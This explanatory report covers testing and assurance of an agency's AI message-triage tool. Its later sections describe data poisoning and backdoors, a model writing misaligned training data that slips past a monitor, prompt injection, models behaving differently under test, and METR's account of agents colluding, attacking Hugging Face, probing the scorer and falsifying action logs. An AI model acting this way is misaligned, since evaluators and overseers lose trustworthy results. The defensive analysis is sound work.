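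A government interviewee told Karner and colleagues that national security bodies generally do assurance well, but outsiders have little way to check this insider's opinion. The bodies do most of their assurance in-house, using model cards, standard sets of questions and ethics panels. The Bailo platform is also organised around models, but much of what could go wrong with the triage tool lies outside the model. Powell and Oswald suggest expanding such platforms to give suppliers and agencies separate workspaces for writing and reviewing system cards.

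The Defence AI Centre's AI Practitioner's Handbook includes templates for documenting whole systems as well as models. *AI and Defence*, Whittaker's summary for a law firm, describes the model card as a short document on a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. It is accompanied by a data card and by a system card, which is meant to be the single authoritative record of risks across the system. The handbook also sets out the assurance process, including the evidence teams need at each step and the officials to whom they should take problems. Its material on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker wrote, so suppliers had less guidance on these subjects, which early system cards had also neglected.

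The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) defines assurance as gathering evidence and structuring it into a logical argument, which is closer to argument-based assurance than to filling in a form. The ministry also has a central AI Assurance Framework, which some of its organisations adapt to their own work. It reports that its organisations need more consistent contract terms and more qualified staff. People whom Karner and colleagues interviewed about defence called AI assurance there "nascent" and "not mature".

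No one seems to have publicly reported a trial of the 2024 template, although the study's main recommendation was to try it on real systems. In their entry in the government's catalogue of assurance techniques, Powell and Oswald explain the method and acknowledge that it needs a lot of expertise and cooperative suppliers, but they give no results from using it. Karner and colleagues mention Bailo and model cards in their account of current practice in national security, but not the template. An agency may have tried it in secret. Until someone publishes results, outsiders can't know how long the card takes to complete or whether it catches problems that a model card would miss.

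### One branch of the triage tool's case

The agency's overall claim is that the triage tool is fit to choose which messages analysts read. One branch of the argument covers performance. Its top claim, taken from the requirements, is that analysts see at least 95% of the important messages overall and at least 90% in each language.

Suppose the agency runs the tool on the traffic from ten past days. Analysts using keyword searches had found 1,500 important messages on those days. The tool puts 1,440 of them, or 96%, in its daily top 2,000.

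| Sub-claim | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The tool finds enough of the important messages | 1,440 of 1,500 overall, and 41 of 45 in the weakest language | The agency |
| Analysts labelled the messages correctly | A cleared laboratory relabels 300 messages without seeing the original labels, and agrees on 288 | Outside assessor |
| The ten days were typical | The mix of languages, message lengths and daily volumes match those of the past year | The agency |
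| The agency will run the version that it tested | Signed hashes of the weights, software and settings | Suppliers, with a check by the agency |

This branch might earn a green mark on a system card, because every sub-claim has evidence and some of that evidence comes from outside the company selling the tool. The weakest language only narrowly passes the 90% threshold, at 41 of 45 (91%), and one more miss would make it fail.

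A sceptical reviewer could still object that the test used only messages that keyword searches had already found. On a normal day about 200 messages are important, and the searches find 150 of them. The agency knows about the other 50 only from reading a small sample of unread messages, which contained too few important ones to test the tool on. It has no evidence of how the tool performs on this quarter of the important messages, which are probably the hardest to find because they contain none of the words that analysts search for.

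The objection is serious because finding those messages is the main reason to buy the tool. At 96%, the tool finds 144 of the 150 messages that the searches find each day, so on these it does slightly worse than the searches it would replace. To reach the required 190, it must also find 46 of the other 50, or 92%.

Filling the gap by random sampling would be slow. About 50 of the 98,000 messages that analysts leave unread each day are important, so all 40 analysts would need five days to read a random 10,000 and would find about five important ones. The agency could more quickly collect messages whose importance emerged later, for instance after an arrest, though these may not be typical. In the meantime, it should narrow the top claim to what the evidence supports, which is that the tool finds 96% of the important messages that keyword searches also find.

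The table of four sub-claims has a gap that becomes visible only when someone tries to prove the top claim wrong. The agency should therefore assign this test to someone who didn't write the case, and record the objection and the reply next to the evidence. It can't do this for every line of a system card, especially on the three-month procurement route that CSIS describes. For the triage tool, it might argue four branches in full, one for each main requirement, and fill in the rest of the card as a form.

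### Why parts that pass can fail together

Even if a supplier has tested every part of the tool and each one exceeds the 95% requirement, the whole tool can miss it. Suppose each message passes through the agency's transcription software, the tuned model and the prime contractor's ranking software, and each of them handles 98% of important messages correctly. If a mistake at any stage is enough to lose a message, the whole tool finds between 94% of important messages, if the three parts all fail on different ones, and 98%, if they all fail on the same ones. If the mistakes are independent, it finds 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94.1%, which is below the requirement.

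Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes each part works as well inside the tool as it did in its own test. The subcontractor may have tested the tuned model on typed messages, while some of the agency's messages are machine transcripts of phone calls. The transcription software may have passed its test by getting 95% of words right, but if the wrong words are mostly names and slang, the transcript may lack the words that make a message important. Running the tool on past traffic might not expose the problem, because a keyword search would also miss a garbled name, so the message would not be among the 1,500.

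The companies may also have tested against different attackers, which is part of the warning from Cobbe, Veale and Singh that Powell and Oswald repeat. The foundation model's developer might have tested against users who try to extract dangerous instructions, the subcontractor against someone who poisons its training data, and the prime contractor against a hacker who breaks into the server. Each choice was sensible for the company that made it, but none covers the attacker who matters most to the agency, a sender who words a message so that the tool ranks it low.

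Testing centres that examine one model at a time can miss such problems. Karner and colleagues warn that national AI laboratories may miss them if they concentrate on individual commercial models. They also warn that AI built into larger systems is difficult to test through competitions such as the Model Arena.

The agency can deal with some of the problem by reviewing documents. Each company lists the types of message, languages, message lengths and attackers its tests covered, and a named engineer compares that list with the conditions the part will face inside the tool. Every mismatch becomes a new sub-claim that needs its own evidence. If the subcontractor's list omits machine transcripts, for example, the engineer can spot the gap before anyone runs a test.

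The comparison won't catch assumptions that nobody thought to write down. For example, the prime contractor's software might cut every message to 300 words to save time. The subcontractor tuned the model on short chat messages, so it would have had no reason to ask about a length limit. A long email with its crucial line at the end would then rank low, even though every part had worked as its maker intended. To find such faults, the agency has to test the assembled tool on its own messages.

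## Testing performance in the conditions of use

A supplier's test score measures how a product performed with the supplier's own data, settings and staff. Even an accurate score can mislead an agency whose data, settings or staff are different.

### Why a supplier's scores do not carry over

Suppose the triage tool also flags urgent messages, such as a warning of an attack within days, and sends them straight to an analyst. The prime contractor tested this feature on 1,000 urgent messages and 1,000 others. The tool flagged 950 of the urgent messages and 10 of the others, so 99% of its flags (950 of 960) were correct.

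At the agency, only 50 of each day's 100,000 messages are urgent. If the tool still finds 95% of urgent messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, an average day looks like this:

- **Correct flags:** 0.95 × 50 = 47.5
- **False alarms:** 0.01 × 99,950 = 999.5
- **Share of flags that are correct:** 47.5 ÷ 1,047 = 4.5%

Analysts would open about 22 flags for each urgent message they found, because urgent messages are far rarer than in the contractor's test, even though the tool is no worse than before. The calculation also assumes that the agency's urgent messages are as easy to recognise as those in the test, and that its ordinary messages are no more likely to be mistaken for urgent ones. If the contractor cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the tool would raise about 147 flags a day, of which 32% would be correct.

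The result also depends on the threshold, the score above which the tool raises a flag. A supplier can lower the threshold so that the tool finds more urgent messages, but this also causes more false alarms. The agency therefore needs figures for both urgent messages found and false alarms at the threshold it will use.

The equipment around an AI system can also affect its performance. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes a police facial recognition system in Cardiff whose cameras failed in extreme heat in August 2022. The replacement camera captured smaller faces at less direct angles, and the software recognised significantly fewer people at its default settings. Accuracy recovered after testers adjusted those settings.

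### Designing an independent test

The agency should first set aside labelled messages that no supplier has seen. These messages should come from whole weeks of recent traffic, including busy days and bad transcripts. Messages from one conversation should stay together, because a tool tuned on the first half of a conversation may perform unusually well on the second half. If the subcontractor studies the tool's misses and repairs the tool, the agency needs new messages for the next test.

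The agency then chooses a measure and records why. For the ranking, the requirements already set the measure as the share of important messages in the top 2,000. For alerts, the agency should count false alarms per day as well as the share of urgent messages found. If each false alarm takes three minutes to dismiss, 1,000 of them take 50 hours of analysts' time, or more than six eight-hour shifts.

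If the tool shows a probability beside each message, the agency should also check that those probabilities are accurate. About 80 of every 100 messages marked 80% likely to be important should prove important. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for the technology trade body techUK, recommends this kind of check because inputs and contexts often change after a controlled test.

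The agency should report results separately for typed messages and machine transcripts in each language. Eight languages and two formats make 16 groups. If each group's check had a 5% chance of wrongly showing a problem, and the checks were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one false warning. If the tool does badly on one group, the agency should therefore test it again on new messages from that group before rejecting it.

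The agency needs separate results for edge cases, which lie just inside the operational design domain, because an average would hide failures on them. Edge cases might include messages that mix two languages or transcripts with half the words missing. The agency also needs to test the tool on messages from outside the domain, such as photographs or text in a ninth language, to check that it passes them to a person. Hostile wording and hidden triggers require separate attack tests.

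Finally, the agency has to test how well analysts work with the tool. Half of them could use it for a week while the others use keyword searches, and then the groups could swap. If the tool puts 96% of important messages in the top 2,000 but analysts recognise only 90% of those, they find about 86% overall. The test should include some messages that the tool has ranked wrongly, to see whether analysts trust it too much.

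Inspectors of British police found that some investigators didn't know that facial recognition matches were intelligence rather than evidence, and that others uploaded blurred photographs, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). An accuracy test of the software alone would not have revealed either problem.

### How many messages are enough?

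Suppose the tool finds 95 of 100 important messages in a test. Its true rate, over all the important messages it might receive, could be higher or lower than 95%. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method that produces a range containing the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests.

One common method, the Wilson interval, includes every true rate *p* for which the observed score is no more than 1.96 standard errors away:

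|0.95 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 100)

Solving for *p* gives a range of about 89% to 98%. The method assumes that the messages are a random sample of those the tool will process, that each is an independent trial, and that the labels are correct.

The same formula casts doubt on two results in the triage tool's assurance case:

| Test result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 89% to 98% |
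| 1,440 of 1,500, all languages | 96% | 94.9% to 96.9% |
| 41 of 45, weakest language | 91% | 79% to 96% |
| 133 of 140, a larger test in one language | 95% | 90.0% to 97.6% |

The tool passed the 90% requirement in its weakest language, but its true rate there could be as low as 79%. To be confident that the true rate exceeds 90%, the agency would need a result like the one in the last row. At 45 known important messages every ten days, collecting 140 would take about a month.

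The agency must decide before the test whether the observed rate or the lower end of the interval has to meet the requirement. If it chooses the lower end, even 1,440 of 1,500 (96%) narrowly misses the 95% target. Using the lower end can lead the agency to reject a good tool if the test is small, while using the observed rate can lead it to accept a bad one. For a tool that selects warnings of attacks, the stricter rule is probably worth the extra labelling that a larger test requires.

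For some failures, the agency wants to see none at all. It might test whether the tool ever ranks a message in an unsupported language instead of passing it to a person. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The agency needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

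To show at 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1%, the agency needs 299 trials without a failure. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Dividing three by the rate gives the approximate number of trials. If one failure occurs, the agency can't discard it. A test designed to allow one failure would need 473 trials to support the 1% claim.

These figures assume that the trials resemble real use, that the tool stays the same and that testers notice every failure. They also assume that the trials are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. If 299 messages come from ten people who all write in a similar way, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials. In Mansfield's study, volunteers walked past police cameras about 4,000 times, and at one threshold the software made two false matches, both involving the same person.

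### What tests of police facial recognition found

Mansfield carried out the study for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. The study is a useful model because NPL tested a supplier's product on real streets with people whose identities it knew. In July and August 2022, NPL sent 405 recruits, mostly extras from acting agencies, through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. Staff scanned each recruit's badge after every walk past the cameras. NPL later replayed the video through NEC's NeoFace software, using a watchlist of the recruits and about 178,000 custody photographs.

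A field trial can't measure how many targets a system misses unless the testers know which targets are present. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Nobody knows how many wanted people the system missed. An intelligence agency could measure misses by secretly adding 200 known important messages to the triage tool's traffic and counting how many reach analysts.

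NeoFace recognised the recruits on 89% of their walks at its default threshold, once NPL had adjusted the face-detection settings. NPL estimated that with a watchlist of 10,000 photographs, NeoFace would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 6,000. To get this figure, NPL divided the false match rate for its much larger watchlist by 17.8, assuming that the rate grows in proportion to the size of the list.

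The recognition rate varied between conditions, which the overall figure did not show. The software recognised 91% of recruits when the street was quieter and 85% when it was crowded. On the busiest day it recognised 91% of people taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter people, probably because others blocked the camera's view. Weather might also have affected the rate, but all five days were sunny.

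NPL judged recognition rates fair across gender and ethnicity at the default threshold, although the rate was 83% for Black women and 90% for everyone else. The difference had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. The lack of a statistically significant difference is a weak reason to call a system fair, because a small test can miss a large gap. An agency should decide how large a gap it would accept, then test enough people or messages to detect a gap that size.

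In 2025 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) reused most of the same images to test Cognitec software, which police use to compare photographs of unknown suspects with custody images in the Police National Database. The table uses figures from NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The false match columns cover searches for people who were not in the test database.

| Threshold | Correct person found | False matches, all searches | False matches, Black women | False matches, white women |
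|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

With the threshold lowered from 0.90 to 0.80, the software found about seven more people in every 100, but false matches were far more common for Black women than for white women. Real searches could produce more false matches at the same threshold, because the police database has about 19 million images and NPL's had 180,000. A false match may harm someone in the database by wrongly presenting them as a suspect.

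Police had used this version of the system since 2021, but the government commissioned the test only in winter 2023, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). By then forces relied on the system, and the results were difficult to act on. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates revealed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

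According to DESIblitz, the police lead for the database said the reversal was meant to protect the public from dangerous people, and that training and human checks protected against the bias. The drop from 56% to 14% does not show how many useful leads police lost. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about eight correct matches in every 100, which suggests that many of the missing leads were false. But NPL's photographs were generally good, and a higher threshold may reject many more correct matches when the photograph is a blurred frame from a security camera. To settle the question, police needed a test on typical case photographs, with investigators reviewing the results.

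The Home Office has since bought another algorithm that it says can run without significant differences between groups. NPL has kept reusing its images, including in a test of Corsight's live system (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). Keeping one well-documented test set lets a buyer compare suppliers and product versions without recruiting hundreds of people for each test.

### Best results and consistent results

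A tool can do well on average and still give different answers to nearly identical inputs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions formed 136 groups of four closely related versions, and each model answered every question six times.

The best five models each answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers estimated how often a model would get every answer right if it tried all four versions of a question four times each. The average for the same five models fell to 86%.

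A model that made mistakes independently on even 3% of tries would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The models did better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time.

The two kinds of mistake need different remedies in the triage tool. Suppose the agency runs 1,000 important messages through the tool twice, and it finds 950 each time. If it misses the same 50 in both runs, running it again doesn't help and the subcontractor has to improve the tool. If only 20 messages are missing from both runs, combining the results finds 980, although analysts may have a longer list to read. The agency should also reword messages slightly without changing their meaning, to check that an important message doesn't drop out of the top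 2,000 because the sender wrote "tomorrow" instead of a date.

The 86% is not an estimate of the triage tool's performance, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, which makes failures more common than in ordinary use. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in interpreting images, and the triage tool handles only text. Even so, the gap is a good reason for an agency to ask suppliers how many times they ran each test and whether they reported the average or the best run.

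### The AI Model Arena and NIST's evaluations

In November 2025, the Defence AI Centre announced the AI Model Arena, a pilot platform for comparing suppliers' models. The British company Advai helped develop it, and the centre aimed to have it running by March 2026. The Arena can assess up to 100 models at once on performance, reliability, robustness and security. It builds on an earlier project in which the Royal Navy tested several suppliers' models side by side.

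In its *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* notice, the Ministry of Defence invites suppliers to compete to detect military objects in images. It offers them representative data and feedback from live exercises, which should reveal problems that standard images miss. Advai (2025) argues that scenarios like this are better than familiar public tests, because developers can train models to do well on those tests without making the models reliable. Advai sells this approach, but its concern about familiar tests is sound.

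When a buyer compares many products, the highest test score tends to overstate how well the winner will perform. Suppose 100 suppliers enter equally good models, each of which finds 90% of targets, and the Arena tests each on 100 images. There is about a 90% probability that at least one model will score 96 or higher by chance. The ministry should therefore retest the leading models on new images.

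In its announcement, the Defence AI Centre describes the Arena as a way to choose candidates for fuller testing before deployment. It also predicts that automated evaluation will eventually provide the same insight as more intensive reviews, in much less time. That seems unlikely for products like the triage tool, whose failures may come from transcription software or tired analysts. The announcement and competition notice give no scores, so they do not show how well the Arena predicts performance in the field.

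In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). If developers never see the data, they can't train their models on the answers.

NIST also runs a long-standing evaluation of facial recognition. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that different products led on different benchmarks in the September 2026 results and that gaps between demographic groups persisted. A buyer therefore can't assume that the latest top-scoring product is the fairest, or that it will lead on the buyer's own data. NIST's scores can help an agency choose which products to test, but an agency buying the triage tool would still need results on its own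 intercepts.

### Testing with classified and simulated data

Real intercepts give the best evidence of how the triage tool will perform, but the agency must first confirm that its legal powers allow it to keep and use them for testing. A list of missed messages would be as sensitive as the intercepts, so the agency could instead tell suppliers the number of misses by type and invent messages that reproduce each fault.

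Simulated messages work well when the content doesn't have to be typical. The agency can send 200,000 in a day to see whether the software keeps up, or use them to check that access controls block access to messages a warrant doesn't cover. It can also write warnings of rare events when it has few real examples. None of these tests exposes a real person's communications, and cleared suppliers may be able to help run them.

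Simulated data is much less useful for estimating what share of important messages the tool finds. People who invent a warning tend to make its meaning clear, whereas real senders use private jokes, misspellings and references to earlier calls. If a language model writes the messages, they may be especially easy for a tool built on a similar model. Similarly, *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from Britain's science ministry (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), notes that testing AI for cyber defence in synthetic environments gives only a limited understanding of real conditions.

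The agency can check its simulation against a small set of real messages. If the tool finds 97% of important simulated messages but only 88% of 300 important real ones, the simulation is too easy. Subtracting nine points from future simulated scores would not fix this, because an update might improve the tool's performance on simulated messages but not on real ones.

NPL's use of extras suggests a compromise. The extras were not wanted by the police, but they walked through real crowds past real cameras. Cleared linguists could similarly role-play conversations in slang over ordinary phones, and the agency could run the recordings through its own transcription software. This would take longer than generating text, but it would test the tool on real accents, background noise and transcription errors.

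Before relying on the tool, the agency should run it alongside keyword searches for a month, without letting its rankings affect which messages analysts read in their normal work. Each day, analysts could also review a sample of messages that the tool ranked highly but the searches missed. Any important messages in the sample would be direct evidence that the tool finds things the searches don't.

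## Testing for attacks and hidden behaviour

A performance test measures how the triage tool handles typical messages, but an attacker looks for a rare message on which it fails, or arranges for the tool to fail on one. The agency should separate four threats by where they enter, because the entry point largely determines which ones it can test for without the supplier's help.

| Threat | How it enters | What the agency can test alone | What it needs from suppliers |
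|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Someone plants examples in data that a developer collects or buys | The behaviour of the finished tool | The datasets, and a version tuned without any suspect batch |
| Backdoor in a supplied model | Through poisoned data, or through an insider who changes the weights directly | Behaviour, by sending many varied messages | The weights, and clean versions for comparison |
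| Hostile instructions | A sender writes text that the model treats as an order | Almost everything, by planting such text in test messages | The hidden instructions and filters around the model |
| Theft or alteration of weights | A thief or insider reaches the files | The security of its own machines, and whether files match their signed hashes | Access logs and prompt reports of any theft |

Theft is the hardest of these for the agency to detect, because its own copy of the model works exactly as it did before while a hostile intelligence service practises attacks on the stolen one.

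### How few poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a percentage of a model's training data. For a large model, even a small percentage is an impractical amount of text. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training text. The documents created a harmless backdoor, which made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

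The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The same pattern appeared when existing models were fine-tuned to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

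This makes auditing a foundation model's data by hand almost hopeless. The 13-billion-weight models trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If the clean documents were about as long, the training data held roughly 155 million documents, and about one in 619,000 was poisoned. An auditor would have to read almost 1.9 million randomly chosen documents to have a 95% chance of coming across even one poisoned document.

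The largest of these models is small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. The study doesn't show that 250 documents could train a model to do something subtler, such as ranking one group's messages low. In a related test with a different backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

### Data that passes screening

Developers screen training data for harmful content, and a supplier may offer the results as evidence. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how well such screening withstands a determined opponent. They told Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in harmful ways its developers did not intend. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production.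 Claude could practise against the monitor. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

The researchers deliberately made the game one-sided. Most outside attackers could not practise against a developer's own monitor, and screening is only one of several defences. But an insider might be able to, and so might anyone if the supplier uses a publicly available filter. Screening can also fail when nobody is attacking. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing examples of an unwanted behaviour from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. In some of their tests at Google DeepMind, dropping certain prompts from the data did not remove the behaviour, but having a different model write the answers to those prompts did.

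Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that testing each batch of data separately to isolate a problem can miss a backdoor that appears only when the suspect batch is combined with the rest. For the triage tool, the subcontractor could tune a trial model on only the second seller's 60,000 messages and see no strange behaviour, even if a model tuned on all the data would have a backdoor.

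In the main experiment, the researchers told a small open-weight model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

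Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name always occur together, so training can attribute the German to either, and it favors the task. Ordinary questions don't involve that task, so the behaviour never appears. Clean lists show the task without the name, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The formula for the share of the behaviour that a question containing the name brings out is:

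*L* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

*p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 76%, but adding unrelated ones (*q* = 0) leaves it at about 3%.

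The effect also appeared with a more worrying behaviour. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating at simple tasks, each with an instruction that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that instruction, the trained model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the examples showed cheating and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed near its original level.

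The language models in these experiments were small, and the researchers created the poisoned data themselves, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in commercial data. It does give the agency a reason to test the model trained on the whole mixture. The subcontractor could also remove marks that identify each seller's messages, such as a distinctive header, since these could serve as triggers. Clarke and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it.

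### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, so a test without the trigger gives the same result for a sabotaged model as for a clean one. Suppose the trigger turns up in one random input in a million. The chance that a single test misses it is 0.999999. If the tests are independent, the chance that 10,000 of them all miss it is that number multiplied by itself 10,000 times:

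1 − 0.999999¹⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − *e*⁻⁰·⁰¹ ≈ 0.00995

The agency therefore has about a 1% chance of encountering the trigger. It would need about 3 million tests, or 30 days of the triage tool's traffic, to raise that to 95%. An attacker can easily choose a rarer trigger. For example, a specific three-word sequence from a vocabulary of 10,000 words is one of a trillion possibilities.

Even when the trigger appears, someone has to notice its effect. If the backdoor moves a message from 900th place to 40,000th, analysts will see the mistake only if they already know that the message was important. The attacker has a large advantage because they can put the trigger in every message that matters instead of waiting for it to occur by chance.

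Testers can instead let the model write freely and hope that it reproduces part of its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a trial on a model with a known backdoor connected to Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

### What inspecting the model adds

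A program able to examine the model's internal workings can narrow the search. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced a scanner that checks open-weight models for backdoors without advance knowledge of the trigger or its effect. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

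The agency can use those figures to estimate how much a clean scan should lower its suspicion. Suppose it starts by thinking there is a 1% chance that the tuned model has a backdoor. The scanner misses 5 in 41, or about 12%, so a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.12%, or one in 800. But the calculation holds only if the attacker used the kind of backdoor in the test. For a more variable backdoor that produced insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models, and it may miss triggers that depend on context. The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 21%.

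Another method compares the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights with those in clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that this flagged every backdoor in its experiments. It also flagged two of six clean models, because their makers had trained them at a slower rate than the clean models used for comparison. Rescaling the measurements removed both false alarms. An agency using this method should ask the subcontractor to fine-tune several clean versions with the same settings as the real one, because a fair comparison requires them.

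A probe is a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in a model's internal signals. In models that researchers had sabotaged themselves, probes detected that harmful behaviour was about to start, with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful case got a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time. A probe can therefore detect a backdoor as it activates, even if nobody ever finds the trigger. But because triggers rarely appear, most of its alarms would probably be false, as with the triage tool's urgent-message flags.

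How easily auditors find a hidden behaviour also depends on how someone planted it. In experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. That tool's advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared on models that had learned from demonstrations and then had the strongest training against confessing. An agency won't know which method an attacker used, so it can't assume that its own audits would succeed more than 80% of the time.

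This kind of inspection is worth doing for the triage tool because it can reveal backdoors that queries would almost certainly miss. It is not yet reliable enough to certify that a model has no backdoors, and most of the evidence comes from small models with backdoors that researchers designed.

### Hostile instructions in the messages

The triage tool reads text written by people who may want to manipulate it. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the message as one stream of text, so it can mistake part of the message for an instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never be able to eliminate it, because current models have no firm boundary between instructions and data. The centre advises developers to limit the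 damage a model can do when it happens.

The agency can test for this without help. It could take the 500 important messages from its rewording test, add hostile text to each and count how many drop out of the top 2,000. It should look at the individual failures as well as the total. If one piece of text pushes 20 different messages out of the top 2,000, the tool could still pass a limit of 25 failures, but a sender could add that text to everything he writes.

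The test should also check whether one message can affect others. If the ranking software shows the model 50 messages at a time, a hostile message might lower the ranks of the other 49. Scoring each message separately would prevent that but take more computing. A tool that can only return a score can at worst misrank messages, but one that can also search databases or send email could leak secrets. The agency should therefore repeat the test whenever a supplier adds a new capability to the tool.

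### When a model behaves differently under test

A model may pass a test and then misbehave in use because the test did not include the trigger for the misbehaviour. The trigger need not be a secret phrase or have been planted on purpose. In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers, with an instruction asking for wrong answers, in the hope that the model would then misbehave only when told to. With no instruction, 0% of its answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned, so a test that used only those questions would have missed the problem. With the training instruction, 10.4% of its answers were misaligned. Even an instruction to give *obvious* answers, which resembles the original but asks for the opposite, produced 2.4%.

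A model may also respond to signs that it is in a test, such as invented names or unusually tidy data. Anthropic now measures how easily its automated audits can be told apart from real use, and has tried giving its auditor real deployment resources to make the audits more realistic. With a hosted product, the supplier's server may simply run a different version or different settings for a test account.

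To check whether the tool behaves differently when it is being tested, the agency could run 500 important messages through an obvious test account and hide 500 similar ones in ordinary traffic. If the tool finds 96% of the first set and 90% of the second, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the agency would have to find the cause. The same comparison could also reveal limits that a supplier had built into its product without telling the agency.

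METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides recent evidence about how far test results can be trusted. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test on tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as running commands. Many of the agents that went on to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that their main aim was apparently to learn how the automated scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

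The agents had already worked out how to produce the codes that would prove success. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions to check that they had obtained the codes legitimately, so they looked for ways to falsify the record. One way was to make it show a different command from the one the agent had run. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 records it examined. The figure is approximate because METR relied heavily on AI programs that it says are often unreliable.

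An evaluator usually treats a high score as evidence of ability and the log as evidence of how the system achieved it. In this case, agents were working to corrupt both. The triage tool has little opportunity to do the same because it ranks text and can't run commands. The risk is greater if the agency buys an agent or uses agents to carry out its tests. The agency should keep the scorer and logs on machines the agents can't reach, rerun a sample of the results, and confirm that each task is possible before setting it.

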